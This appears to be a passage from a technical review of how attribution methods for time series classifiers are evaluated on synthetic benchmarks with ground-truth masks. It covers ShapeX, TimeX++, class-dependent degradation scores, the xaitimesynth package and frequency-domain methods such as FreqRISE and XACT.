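1. Before explaining anything, it learns a small set of shapelets, which are typical short patterns, from the training data. It selects for patterns that help to predict the labels, match real stretches of the series and differ from one another.
2. In a new series, it finds the stretches that resemble each shapelet closely enough.
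3. It removes segments in different combinations by drawing a straight line between their two ends, and records the network's output each time.
4. From these outputs it computes a Shapley value for each segment. To save time, it considers only combinations of segments that are connected to the one in question.
5. It spreads the size of that value evenly over the segment's time steps.

The results for the CNN and the LSTM, again as AUC-PR, were:

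| Network | Method | Count, equal | Count, high | Type, equal | Type, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.339 | 0.410 | 0.343 | 0.353 |
| CNN | TimeX | 0.261 | 0.311 | 0.141 | 0.232 |
| CNN | TimeX++ | 0.318 | 0.196 | 0.116 | 0.117 |
| CNN | ShapeX | 0.620 | 0.810 | 0.695 | 0.679 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.475 | 0.514 | 0.247 | 0.445 |
| LSTM | TimeX | 0.241 | 0.501 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
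| LSTM | TimeX++ | 0.377 | 0.480 | 0.131 | 0.317 |
| LSTM | ShapeX | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.603 | 0.670 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from the transformer results that TimeX and TimeX++ tend to mark outliers, while ShapeX "remains stable across all datasets". On the count data, TimeX++ fell from 0.639 with high motifs to 0.368 with equal ones, and TimeX fell from 0.444 to 0.369. On the type data, TimeX fell from 0.380 to 0.248.

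It is reasonable to think that TimeX++ was partly finding outliers with the transformer and with MultiRocket, a convolutional classifier on which it fell from 0.635 to 0.351, but this explanation does not hold in general. With the transformer, ShapeX also fell on the count data, from 0.811 to 0.641, which was a bigger fall than TimeX's. Integrated Gradients did worse with equal motifs in every pair. With the CNN, TimeX++ did better on the equal count data than on the high version, and equally badly on both versions of the type data.

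A method can also score lower on the equal data even if it doesn't look for outliers. The network can detect motifs more easily when they stand out, so it may rely on them more. If it responds to the extreme values in a high motif, a map that marks those values is correct. One could separate the two explanations by scoring a simple program that marks the most extreme values without access to the network. If TimeX++ beat the program by as much on the high motifs as on the equal ones, outliers would explain little of its success.

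ShapeX has the best AUC-PR in all eight comparisons in the table, but it loses on the other two metrics more often than its designers suggest when they describe a "slight performance decline". On area under precision (AUP), which averages precision over all cut-offs, it scored 0.425 with the CNN on the high type data, against 0.648 for Integrated Gradients and 0.618 for Dynamask. On the equal count data with the transformer, its AUR was 0.368, against 0.631 for TimeX. AUR is a poor measure, as explained above, but the lower precision may reflect a real drawback of scoring whole segments. If a segment extends past the end of a motif, the extra steps get the same score as the rest.

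### Does the map depend on the network?

ShapeX scores almost the same whichever network it explains. On the count data with high motifs, its AUC-PR is 0.811 for the transformer, 0.810 for the CNN, 0.817 for the LSTM and 0.825 for MultiRocket. TimeX++ ranges from 0.196 to 0.639 on the same data. Huang and colleagues see this stability as a sign that ShapeX captures true causal relationships.

It could also mean that the map depends more on the data than on the network. ShapeX learns its shapelets from the labelled training series and uses the network only later, to score the segments. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that skips the segments and uses similarity to the shapelets directly as the attribution map, which by their description does not involve the network at all. On heartbeat recordings, where the mask marks the sharp central spike of each beat, this version had an AUC-PR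 of 0.698, compared with 0.723 for the full method and 0.660 for TimeX++.

A second experiment also indicates that finding the motifs in the data accounts for most of the score. Replacing the shapelet learner with one from an existing classifier, while still using the network to score the segments, lowered AUC-PR on the transformer's count data from 0.641 to 0.183 for equal motifs and from 0.811 to 0.252 for high ones.

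Four good networks may well rely on the same motifs, and if they do, their maps should agree. But a localization metric can't be used to distinguish a map that accurately describes the network from one that accurately describes the dataset. This concern also applies to TimeX and TimeX++, but less strongly. Their generators also train on many samples and can learn where the informative patterns usually are, but their training targets come from the network's behaviour rather than the labels.

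A stable explanation is also not evidence that the prediction is correct. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate manipulation of several explainers, including TimeX++. They found that an attack can make a prediction wrong while its explanation stays plausible and consistent.

### WebTraffic

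ShapeX's generator makes the planted pattern less conspicuous. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) instead changed the background, introducing WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset that imitates the number of visits to a website. Each series covers one week at ten-minute intervals, for a total of 1,008 time steps. The dataset has ten classes, one for ordinary traffic and nine for disturbances such as added spikes or a stretch where the values are cut off.

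A daily rhythm makes the test harder than plain noise does. Traffic peaks every day in every class, so a method that marks the highest values will often mark an ordinary busy period. Some disturbances can be recognized only by comparison with the rhythm, because a value that is normal at noon may be abnormal at night. The network may then need the surrounding days for comparison, although the mask marks only the disturbed stretch. A few rules still generate the background, while real traffic also has holidays, outages and slow trends.

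### When the designers of a method also design its test

Queen et al., Huang et al. and Early et al. each published a method and the synthetic data to test it in the same paper. Queen et al.'s TimeX ranked first on its own synthetic data in 10 of 12 comparisons (three metrics on four datasets), and Huang et al.'s ShapeX had the highest AUC-PR on all of its own synthetic datasets.

This can happen without bad faith, because researchers design both the method and the data around the same idea of what an explanation should look like. TimeX penalises differences between neighbouring scores, and three of its four datasets contain unbroken planted stretches. ShapeX looks for recurring shapes, which its generator inserts into the data. The match does not fully explain TimeX's results, since TimeX also beat the older methods on the separate spikes of FreqShapes.

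Reuse by competitors only partly solves this problem. Liu and colleagues tested TimeX++ on the four TimeX datasets, which they had not designed, and it came first in 9 of 12 comparisons. But TimeX++ builds on TimeX and keeps its mask sampling, its penalty on neighbouring scores and its value of r, so the data suit it for the same reasons. The scores of the older methods also match those in the TimeX paper to the fourth decimal place, including the margins of error. Liu and colleagues apparently copied them without checking whether the older methods had been set up well. Its developers present TimeX++ again in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) and add counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the network to predict another class.

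A competitor's four new motif datasets were a harder test. With the transformer, TimeX still beat Integrated Gradients on all four, though by less than 0.01 on two. With the CNN and the LSTM, Integrated Gradients beat both TimeX and TimeX++ on all four. This may be because TimeX can hide cells from a transformer's attention but has to overwrite them for other networks.

Huang and colleagues, as competitors, also have an interest in the outcome. They ran the other methods with default settings unless they specified otherwise, and those defaults may not suit series of 800 steps. Queen and colleagues advise a lower r when the informative pattern is sparse. Some of the other methods' losses on the motif data could therefore come from a lack of tuning.

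Temporal Saliency Rescaling also lost its clear lead when Höllig and colleagues tested it. Independent testing is more informative when the testers retrain the networks, tune every method with equal effort and include an attribution map made without the network. Adding such a map takes little effort and would show how much of a high score could come from the data alone.

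## One pattern at two strengths: when the two kinds of score disagree

Huang and colleagues generated separate datasets to compare high motifs with low ones. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, put both heights into one dataset, with height as the only difference between the two classes. They wanted to know why the same attribution method often scores well on one class and badly on the other. They tested existing methods, none of which were their own.

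They had already seen the problem on real recordings in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, which tested five attribution methods on four public datasets. They overwrote up to half of each series with six kinds of replacement and a range of constants from −2 to 2. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between classes. The researchers suspected that the networks caused these gaps. If a network associates long runs of zeros with one class, overwriting a series from that class with zeros may strengthen the prediction, even when the map marks the right cells. But real recordings have no mask, so the researchers could not tell whether the maps were actually worse for some classes.

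### Eight datasets with one difference each

Each synthetic series has one channel and 150 time steps of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The generator adds a pattern inside a window at a random position, and the mask covers the whole window. There are four patterns. In the formulas, A is the height, L is the length of the window, and t is the step within the window, counted from 0:

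| Pattern | Value added at step t |
|---|---|
| Level | A |
| Pulse | A · exp(−(t − L/2)² / 2σ²), with σ = L/6 |
| Sine | A · sin(2πt/10) |
| Trend | A · t/(L − 1) |

Both classes contain the same pattern, but it is always weaker or shorter in class 0. In the four amplitude datasets, every window lasts 60 steps, and A is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the four length datasets, A is always 2, and the window lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

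For each dataset, Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime (a CNN that applies filters of several lengths in parallel) on 1,000 series, then computed gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps for 300 test series. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on the amplitude-pulse data, where it was 72.3%, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the class labels) of 0.70.

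Each map explains the class the network predicted, but the results are sorted by true class. InceptionTime misclassifies about 83 of the 300 amplitude-pulse series, so its maps for those series explain the wrong class. Yet its gradient maps have the highest mask-based score in the comparison, 0.750 for class 1. Finding a pulse is easier than measuring its height, so a map can mark the pulse correctly even when the network predicts the wrong class.

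### The degradation score

The researchers scored every map against the mask with normalised AUC-PR, which corrects for the prevalence of 20% or 40%. They also calculated the degradation score (DS), a perturbation metric that compares two ways of damaging the same series. One starts with the highest-scoring cell and works down, and the other starts with the lowest-scoring cell and works up. After each overwritten cell, one records the network's probability for the class:

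DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (probability after overwriting the i lowest cells − probability after overwriting the i highest cells)

Suppose m, the number of overwritten cells, is 3. Overwriting from the bottom of the ranking leaves probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and overwriting from the top leaves 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The differences are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.70, so the DS is 0.5. The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the cells at the bottom mattered more.

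In each series, Baer and colleagues overwrote as many cells as the window contains, using either zeros or noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the length datasets, they therefore overwrote 60 of the 150 cells in a class 1 series but only 30 in a class 0 series, so the test is not quite the same for the two classes.

### Opposite results

Averaged over networks and methods, the mask-based score was higher for class 1, which had the stronger pattern, in seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the length-level dataset, where the class 1 maps were close to random. The degradation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. A researcher with no mask, relying on the degradation score, would usually have concluded that the maps were better for the weaker pattern, even though they usually overlapped more with the stronger one.

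The rank correlations between the two scores, averaged by dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 for class 0 of amplitude-sine to 0.29 for class 1 of length-sine.

The averages hide a large difference between the networks. These are results for amplitude-sine, which ResNet classified with 99.7% accuracy and InceptionTime with 100%. The degradation scores are for replacement with noise:

| Network and method | AUC-PR, class 0 | AUC-PR, class 1 | DS, class 0 | DS, class 1 |
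|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.551 | −0.072 |
| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.334 | 0.229 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.261 | 0.434 |

Occlusion located the stronger sine equally well on both networks, but the degradation score was better for class 0 on ResNet and for class 1 on InceptionTime.

On at least three more datasets, InceptionTime's degradation scores rank the two classes' maps in the same order as the mask-based scores. On amplitude-trend, for example, its average degradation score over the three methods and both replacements is 0.14 for class 0 and 0.41 for class 1. The reversal in the overall averages therefore comes largely from ResNet. With only two networks, each apparently trained once per dataset, we can't tell which network's behaviour is more typical.

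The replacement value also affects the degradation scores. For Integrated Gradients on InceptionTime and amplitude-trend, the scores were 0.181 and 0.331 with noise but −0.011 and 0.718 with zeros, even though the attribution maps were the same in both tests.

Baer and colleagues conclude that perturbation analysis does not reliably show whether a map highlights the pattern, and the ResNet results support this. They also conclude that attribution methods actually perform differently across classes, because the gap between classes also appears in the mask-based score. This conclusion is weaker, because the mask-based score can differ between classes even when the maps describe the network equally well.

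### A gap that needs no network

A program that ranks the cells of a level series by their values, without using the network, scores higher on class 1 than on class 0 only because the pattern stands out more in class 1. Values inside the window average 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1, and values outside it average 0. With noise of standard deviation 1, a random window cell ranks above a random background cell 76% of the time for class 0 and 92% of the time for class 1. The program's normalised AUC-PR is about 0.46 for class 0 and 0.82 for class 1.

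Integrated Gradients and similar methods can have the same bias, as they did on the Maryland data. The program also beats every tested method on amplitude-level, where the best results were 0.435 for class 0 and 0.503 for class 1. Either the maps were poor or the networks did not use the whole window.

The metric itself creates a smaller gap between short and long windows. At height 2, the program separates window from background equally well whether the window has 30 or 60 steps, but its normalised AUC-PR is about 0.73 for the short window and 0.82 for the long one. Normalisation fixes the scores of a random map and a perfect one, but scores in between still depend on prevalence. The measured gap on length-pulse was wider, at 0.22 against 0.47 on average, so the metric cannot explain all of it.

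These calculations also bear on a correction the researchers proposed in their earlier paper, which subtracts a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class averages, so a method that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other drops from 0.5 to 0. The penalty makes such gaps visible, but it also lowers a method's score for differences that the data or the network may cause.

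### What the networks may be using

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their mask-based score is highest for maps that cover the full window, although a network may legitimately use something narrower, such as the points where a level begins and ends. This would explain the odd result on length-level, where the inside of a 30-step level looks just like the inside of a 60-step one and only the distance between the edges differs. A map that ranks the three cells on either side of each edge highest, and the rest at random, has a normalised AUC-PR close to 0 for a 60-step window, even if it describes the network perfectly.

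But edges cannot easily explain the worst scores on this dataset. InceptionTime's occlusion maps scored −0.183 for class 1. A map would have to rank about 35 background cells above all the others to score that low, and that is far too many to call an edge. Something outside the window probably influenced the maps.

One candidate is the standardisation that the researchers applied before training. They seem to have rescaled each series separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, since they remark that a zero then equals the sample mean. A long raised window increases the mean of the series, so subtracting the mean lowers the background. In length-level, the background cells then average about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. That difference is enough to separate the classes almost without error, using only cells that the mask marks as 0.

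The sine datasets have a similar leak. A sine of height 2 increases the spread of the series more than one of height 1, so rescaling shrinks the background noise more. In amplitude-sine, the background's standard deviation becomes about 0.75 in class 1 and 0.91 in class 0. The replacement noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it no longer matches the background it was meant to imitate. Rescaling every series with the same mean and standard deviation, computed over the whole dataset, would prevent both leaks. But the replacement noise would still be too strong, because the background's standard deviation in amplitude-sine would be about 0.82 in both classes.

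The mask-based score would also be lower if the network needed only part of a window. The middle third of a pulse window holds 84% of the pulse's energy (the sum of its squared values), and the second half of a trend window holds about 88% of the trend's. A map that ranks the rest of the window low is probably right, but it gets a lower score. Even in a level window, where all cells are equally informative, averaging 22 of the 60 cells is enough to tell height 1 from height 2 with 99% accuracy. But the number of cells needed is the same for both classes, so a network's use of only part of the window explains low scores better than it explains a gap between classes.

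A network might also detect only the high sine and predict class 0 whenever it is absent. A correct map for a class 0 series would then probably not mark the low sine, which would produce the lower mask-based scores that the researchers found. In the length datasets, the evidence for class 0 may lie outside the mask, in the cells where a longer pattern would have continued.

This explanation fits only part of the perturbation results. Overwriting cells in a class 0 series can hardly create a high sine, so the network should keep predicting class 0, and class 1 should have the higher degradation score. On amplitude-sine, class 1 has the higher score for InceptionTime, but class 0 has the higher score for ResNet.

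ResNet may assign damaged series to class 1 by default. Overwriting the window leaves a series with no pattern, and neither class contains such series, so training does not determine how a network classifies them. If ResNet assigns them to class 1, a class 1 series keeps its prediction whichever order the cells are overwritten in, and its degradation score is near 0 whichever cells the map marks. Serramazza and colleagues saw a similar default in all four of their classifiers. Baer and colleagues take the high test accuracy as assurance that a bias towards one class did not cause the gaps, but accuracy on intact series cannot reveal a bias that appears only after damage. A simple check would be to overwrite cells in random order and record which class gains.

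The experiment shows that changing the pattern's height or length is enough to produce gaps between classes in both kinds of score. It does not measure what the networks use, so it cannot show whether the gaps come from edges, partial windows, recognition by weakness or leaks into the background.

### xaitimesynth

In March 2026, Baer published a generalised version of this generator as the package xaitimesynth. Until then, most research groups wrote their own code to place patterns and record masks. Of the eight packages Baer compares, only xaitimesynth both generates synthetic series and scores maps against their masks.

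The package keeps the additive model. The background can be Gaussian or uniform noise, a random walk, a seasonal wave, a trend, or a sum of several of these. The built-in patterns include peaks, troughs and pulses. Any background can also serve as a pattern, and users can supply their own functions. To imitate amplitude-sine, users can give both classes Gaussian noise and add a wave with a period of 10 steps in a random window covering 40% of the series. The wave has an amplitude of 1 in one class and 2 in the other.

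According to xaitimesynth's *YAML Configuration Reference*, a short text file can hold all the settings for generating a dataset, including the random seed. It specifies the position of each pattern, the channels that carry it and the balance of the classes. The window length can be fixed, drawn from a list or drawn from a range. A randomly placed pattern that appears in several channels starts at the same step in all of them unless the user chooses independent positions.

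The package also includes a ready-made dataset, Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, which is a classic test for time series classifiers, and adds masks to it. Each series has 128 steps, and its class depends on whether a window of 32 to 96 steps contains a plateau, a rising ramp or a falling ramp. As xaitimesynth's *Datasets* explains, the window in this version can start anywhere it fits, whereas in the original it never starts before step 16.

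The xaitimesynth package standardises the data, the masks and the localization metrics. Users have to supply their own networks, attribution methods and perturbation metrics, so they cannot study the disagreement between the two kinds of score with the package alone. They also have to make sure that the planted pattern is the only difference between the classes. Baer warns that a network may use unintended differences in the statistics of the series. The default setting, which rescales each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, can introduce such differences, but users can turn it off.

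By default, the code in xaitimesynth's *Metrics* scores each channel separately and then averages the scores. A channel without a pattern gets an AUC-PR of 0 regardless of the map. If two of six channels carry a pattern, as in the frequency-sum data, a perfect map averages only 0.33. A map that finds the right time steps in those two channels but puts even higher scores on the four empty ones also gets 0.33. The average therefore misses the error that Ismail and colleagues found most often, identifying the right moment but the wrong channel. Detecting it requires ranking the cells of all channels together.

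A different problem with relevance mass accuracy is that it works only if no score is negative. If the scores total 5 inside the mask and −3 outside, the result is 5 / (5 − 3) = 2.5, although the documentation gives a maximum of 1. Users of signed methods such as Integrated Gradients must either drop the negative scores or take their absolute values, and the choice can change the ranking of the methods.

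Random maps do not always score exactly 0 on normalised AUC-PR, which matters here too. In an example in xaitimesynth's *Package Overview*, with 100 time steps and windows covering 30% of them, random maps score 0.072. Several of the results on the level and trend datasets are smaller than that, so interpreting them fairly requires scoring random maps with the same code.

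## Class differences that have no position in time

In all the datasets so far, the pattern that determines the class occurs at particular time steps. Even in the frequency-sum data, each frequency is confined to a burst. But classes can also differ in a property of the whole series, such as its frequency, trend, phase or overall amplitude, and a mask over time steps cannot locate such a difference.

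Take two classes of 100-step series. Each series is one sine wave that starts at a random point of its cycle and completes 5 cycles in class A and 8 in class B. As in those bursts, a single value carries no information about the frequency. Three neighbouring values do. For a sine wave with f cycles,

xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(2πf/100) · xₙ

and the factor in front of xₙ is 1.90 for class A and 1.75 for class B. Without noise, any three consecutive steps therefore settle the class, unless the middle value is zero. There are 98 such triples, and a network may use one of them or all of them. The only mask that treats them alike marks every step. Prevalence is then 1, every map has perfect precision, and normalised AUC-PR is 0/0.

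Attribution methods return a map anyway. Suppose a network measures the strength of the 5-cycle wave in the series:

P = (Σ xₙ cos(2π·5n/100))² + (Σ xₙ sin(2π·5n/100))²

For a class A series, the gradient of P at step n is 100·xₙ, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 50·xₙ². The calculation is correct, but the resulting attribution is just the squared series multiplied by 50. It peaks at every crest and trough and falls to zero at every zero crossing, so it looks as if only the values away from the crossings matter.

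When the classes differ in trend, a correct gradient map is misleading in a different way. The standard estimate of a slope weights each time step by its distance from the middle of the series, so the map is zero in the middle, although the series rises there as steeply as anywhere else.

### Ten experiments with sums of sine waves

*What about the Latent Space?* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) compares localized patterns with whole-series properties, which it calls latent features. Its generator builds each univariate series from one or ten sine waves plus noise. In four experiments, the class depends on whether the series contains a shapelet, a short pattern that lasts a fifth of the series and sits at the start, middle, end or a random position. In the other six, the classes differ in the frequency, phase or amplitude of the waves (two experiments each). The generator draws the property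 that determines the class from a different distribution for each class, and everything else from a shared one.

They trained six networks, two of them with the saliency guided procedure of Ismail and colleagues. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Network | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM, saliency guided | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
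| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100 |
| CNN | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| CNN, saliency guided | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 100 |
| TCN | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

The attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple substitute model, as LEFTIST does. For the LSTM with input-cell attention, the attention weights served as a fifth map. Schröder and colleagues conclude from visual inspection and quantitative scores that the methods produce no interpretable output when the class depends on a latent feature. Poor network accuracy cannot explain this result for frequency and amplitude, because every network was at least 90% accurate on both. On phase, however, the two plain LSTMs performed close to chance, so their maps for that feature are not evidence against the methods.

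Some of the three properties are also easier to locate in time than others. If the amplitude were exactly 1 in one class and 3 in the other, any value more than 1 away from zero would identify the high-amplitude class, and 78% of the steps in that class would qualify. No single step would identify the low-amplitude class. The evidence for phase is probably clearest at the start. In the usual formula, the first value of a sine wave depends only on its amplitude and phase, while later values also depend on its frequency, which varies between samples. This would explain why the plain LSTMs failed and the one with direct access to early steps did not.

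An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* (2023), called the result a systematic failure. In the sine example, though, Integrated Gradients computes exactly what it should, and the problem is that the answer has to be given as one score per time step. The group seems to have come to a similar view, since Schröder and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention could be refined into methods that score latent features.

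They advise practitioners to start by comparing maps from several kinds of method. If the maps mark one segment, the class probably depends on a shapelet. If the maps are unreadable, practitioners should try counterfactual explanations. Native Guide's counterfactuals made the class difference visible in the amplitude and phase experiments. The next steps are to check faithfulness scores and then switch to a network with built-in attention. Practitioners who already suspect a particular property should compute it first and train the network on it.

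Inferring a shapelet from one marked segment is risky. If a network distinguishes the two sine waves using only steps 40 to 42, its attribution map should be compact, even though those steps contain nothing special.

### Moving the scores to frequencies

The workshop paper states that no existing method could highlight latent information in a trained network. But *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, March 2023) had already described one for frequencies. This method uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which represents a series as a sum of waves with 0, 1, 2, … cycles and can be reversed without loss.

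Adding two layers in front of a trained network lets an attribution method score the frequencies in a series. The first layer converts the series to its frequencies and the second converts the frequencies back, so the network receives the same input as before and needs no retraining. The attribution method computes its scores between the two layers.

Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the output and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. The extra step works the same way. If sₖₙ is the height of wave k at step n, the heights of all waves at that step add up to xₙ, and the relevance of frequency k is

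Rₖ = Σₙ (sₖₙ / xₙ) · Rₙ

where Rₙ is the relevance of step n. Suppose the value at one step is 3, of which one wave contributes 2 and another 1. A relevance of 0.6 at that step then splits into 0.4 and 0.2. The total over all frequencies equals the total over all time steps. Where waves nearly cancel, the ratios become very large, so Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

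The same approach covers properties that change over time. The short-time DFT cuts the series into windows and transforms each one separately, producing a grid of time-frequency cells that each represent one frequency in one window. Shorter windows locate an event more precisely in time but measure its frequency less precisely.

### Finding four known frequencies

To test this, Vielhaben and colleagues generated series of 2,560 steps, each a sum of sine waves with fewer than 60 cycles. The class depends on which of four target frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles) are present, so there are 16 classes. A small fully connected network reached 99.9% accuracy with almost no noise and 99.7% with noise of standard deviation 0.8. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target frequencies in the sample. Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient times input all got the same results:

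| Where the scores are placed | Little noise | Noisy | Gradient alone, little noise | Gradient alone, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window of 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window of 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window of 1/10 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The drop to 0.80 in the noisy case comes from frequencies above 60, which contain only noise. The noise has about 1.3 times the energy of a single sine wave but spreads over about 1,280 frequencies. Each frequency gets a tiny score, and these scores add up.

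Time-domain maps have no comparable number, because a time mask would cover the whole series. In Vielhaben and colleagues' example, relevance is spread almost evenly over time but concentrated on the four targets in the frequency domain.

The frequency mask is also incomplete, because it cannot mark absent frequencies. A sample with 5 and 16 cycles belongs to its class partly because 32 and 53 are absent. In one class, all four are absent, so the mask is empty. Methods that multiply by the strength of a frequency also give absent frequencies no relevance, so their scores against the mask do not reflect this omission.

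*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to test a method that needs only the network's outputs. The method deletes a random half of the frequencies, converts the rest back to a time series and records the network's output. It repeats this 3,000 times, then scores each frequency by the average output over the trials in which that frequency was kept.

For an ideal network and a sample with two target frequencies, the output stays at 1 only if both survive. When one survives, the other also survives half the time, so each target scores 0.5 and everything else scores 0.25. With four targets, the scores are 1/8 for each target and 1/16 for everything else, and the sampling error is only about 0.006.

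FreqRISE ranked the target frequencies first in every sample, whether or not the training data were noisy. Integrated Gradients and LRP both placed 99.1% of them correctly for the network trained with little noise. For the network trained with noise, they placed only 52.4% and 63.8% correctly, although the network itself was 100% accurate. The test samples contained no noise, so the two methods must have ranked irrelevant sine waves above the targets.

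There is good reason to trust FreqRISE here. Deleting a frequency from one of these series leaves a sum of fewer sine waves, which is usually a plausible sample, often from another class. The overwritten inputs in the earlier benchmarks resembled their networks' training data much less. The irrelevant waves also have the same amplitude as the targets, so a program that selected strong frequencies without using the network would return up to 50 candidates, of which at most four would be correct.

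FreqRISE's weakness is that it never gives any frequency a score of zero. Its maps had an entropy (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) of 7.09, close to the maximum of 7.15 for 1,281 frequencies. Brüsch and colleagues lowered it to 1.17 by deleting all but the top 0.3% of scores. That leaves about four frequencies, which matches the largest number of targets, but on real data nobody would know where to set the cutoff.

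They also compared domains on AudioMNIST, a set of recordings of spoken digits, by deleting the 5% to 50% of each input with the highest attribution and measuring how much of the network's confidence remained. For digit recognition, maps made by random masking scored 0.207 in the time domain, 0.119 in the frequency domain and 0.076 in the time-frequency domain, where lower is better. But Integrated Gradients scored 0.121 in the time domain, almost the same as random masking in the frequency domain. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against such comparisons between domains, because deleting 10% of the time steps damages a recording differently from deleting 10% of the frequencies.

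### Successors

*Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends Integrated Gradients to any domain reachable by a reversible, differentiable transformation, including the complex-valued output of the DFT. Vielhaben and colleagues had limited their layers to linear transformations.

Other methods learn the mask instead of sampling it. FLEXtime, a 2025 method from the FreqRISE group, splits a series into frequency bands and learns which bands the network's prediction depends on, but it cannot represent a frequency that matters only for a moment. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with XACT, a method that gives every time-frequency cell a weight between 0 and 1, converts the weighted cells back to a series, and adjusts the weights until few cells remain and the prediction is unchanged. XACT also works with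 wavelets, which use short windows for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies.

The synthetic data imitate telephone dial tones. Each of the 12 keys has its own pair of frequencies, which the generator places in one of ten time windows. The generator also adds noise and up to four other frequencies, which may be just as strong. The mask marks two of 330 cells. For XACT, 97.0% of the top two scores fell on the marked cells, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for LRP. XACT and FreqRISE both scored 0.97 on AUC-PR.

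These results apply only to the short-time DFT. The generator built the samples on the same grid of windows that the methods used for their maps, so every tone fits exactly into one cell. Frehr and colleagues did not use the dial tones to test the wavelet versions, where the tones would not fit the cells as neatly.

An experiment on sleep recordings gives a further reason to distrust perturbation metrics. It started from an empty signal and added the cells that FreqRISE ranked highest. The average probability of the correct class soon reached 0.95, although the network classifies only 80% of the complete recordings correctly. Evidently, the selected cells pushed the network towards the correct class for some recordings that it misclassifies when they are complete.

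### What a frequency mask takes for granted

A frequency mask can mark the difference between the two sine waves, but it makes the test too easy to pass. A class A series contains only one frequency, so the formula of Vielhaben and colleagues assigns all the relevance to it, whatever the network does. A network that used only the first value would get the same perfect frequency map as one that measured the frequency. A map over time steps would tell the two networks apart. Adding other waves makes the test harder to pass by accident, but it also penalises a correct map of a network that uses a short stretch of the series, because the formula divides the relevance of those few steps among all the waves.

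The choice of grid also affects the score. In the four-frequency test, LRP's score fell from 0.94 to 0.36 when the same relevance for the same network was expressed over short windows instead of frequencies. A wave with 5 cycles per series completes only half a cycle in a window one tenth as long as the series, so no cell in that grid can represent it cleanly.

Choosing a domain for the mask means assuming how the network represents the signal. A mask over time steps suits a network that responds to local shapes, and a mask over frequencies suits one that measures the strength of whole waves. Even networks with the same architecture can differ in this. Vielhaben and colleagues trained one network on the raw waveforms of AudioMNIST and another on their frequency spectra, both to recognise the speaker's sex. When the two networks' relevance scores were compared in the frequency domain, their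 average correlation was only 0.43. The spectrum network relied mostly on the fundamental frequency of the voice, while the waveform network also used its multiples. A mask that marked only the fundamental would have given the waveform network's maps a lower score for correctly including those multiples.

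## Checking that the network relies on the planted feature

The two AudioMNIST networks recognised the speaker's sex from partly different frequencies, so no single mask could describe both. Mask-based scores leave no room for such differences, because they depend on a four-step argument:

1. The planted feature is the only difference between the classes.
2. The network classifies accurately.
3. Therefore the network relies on the planted feature.
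4. Therefore a correct attribution map marks the whole feature and nothing else.

Baer defends the argument only up to step 3, and claims only that it is likely to hold. Step 4 is a much stronger claim, because a network can rely on the feature while using only one of its cells. Turbé and colleagues challenged this step when they criticised the Maryland benchmark, and added that a network may also use cells outside the block.

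### Part of the feature, or something else

On the Maryland data, three of the 900 cells in the middle block are enough for 95% accuracy, and a network can recognise a raised level from its edges alone. The same problem arises with graph neural networks, which take in graphs (nodes joined by links). A common benchmark for these networks plants a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) for attribution methods to find. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle by themselves.

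The paper's remedy is to search for the most compact pattern that determines the class and use it as the mask. This would not work for the Maryland block, because all 121 million ways to choose three of its cells are equally good.

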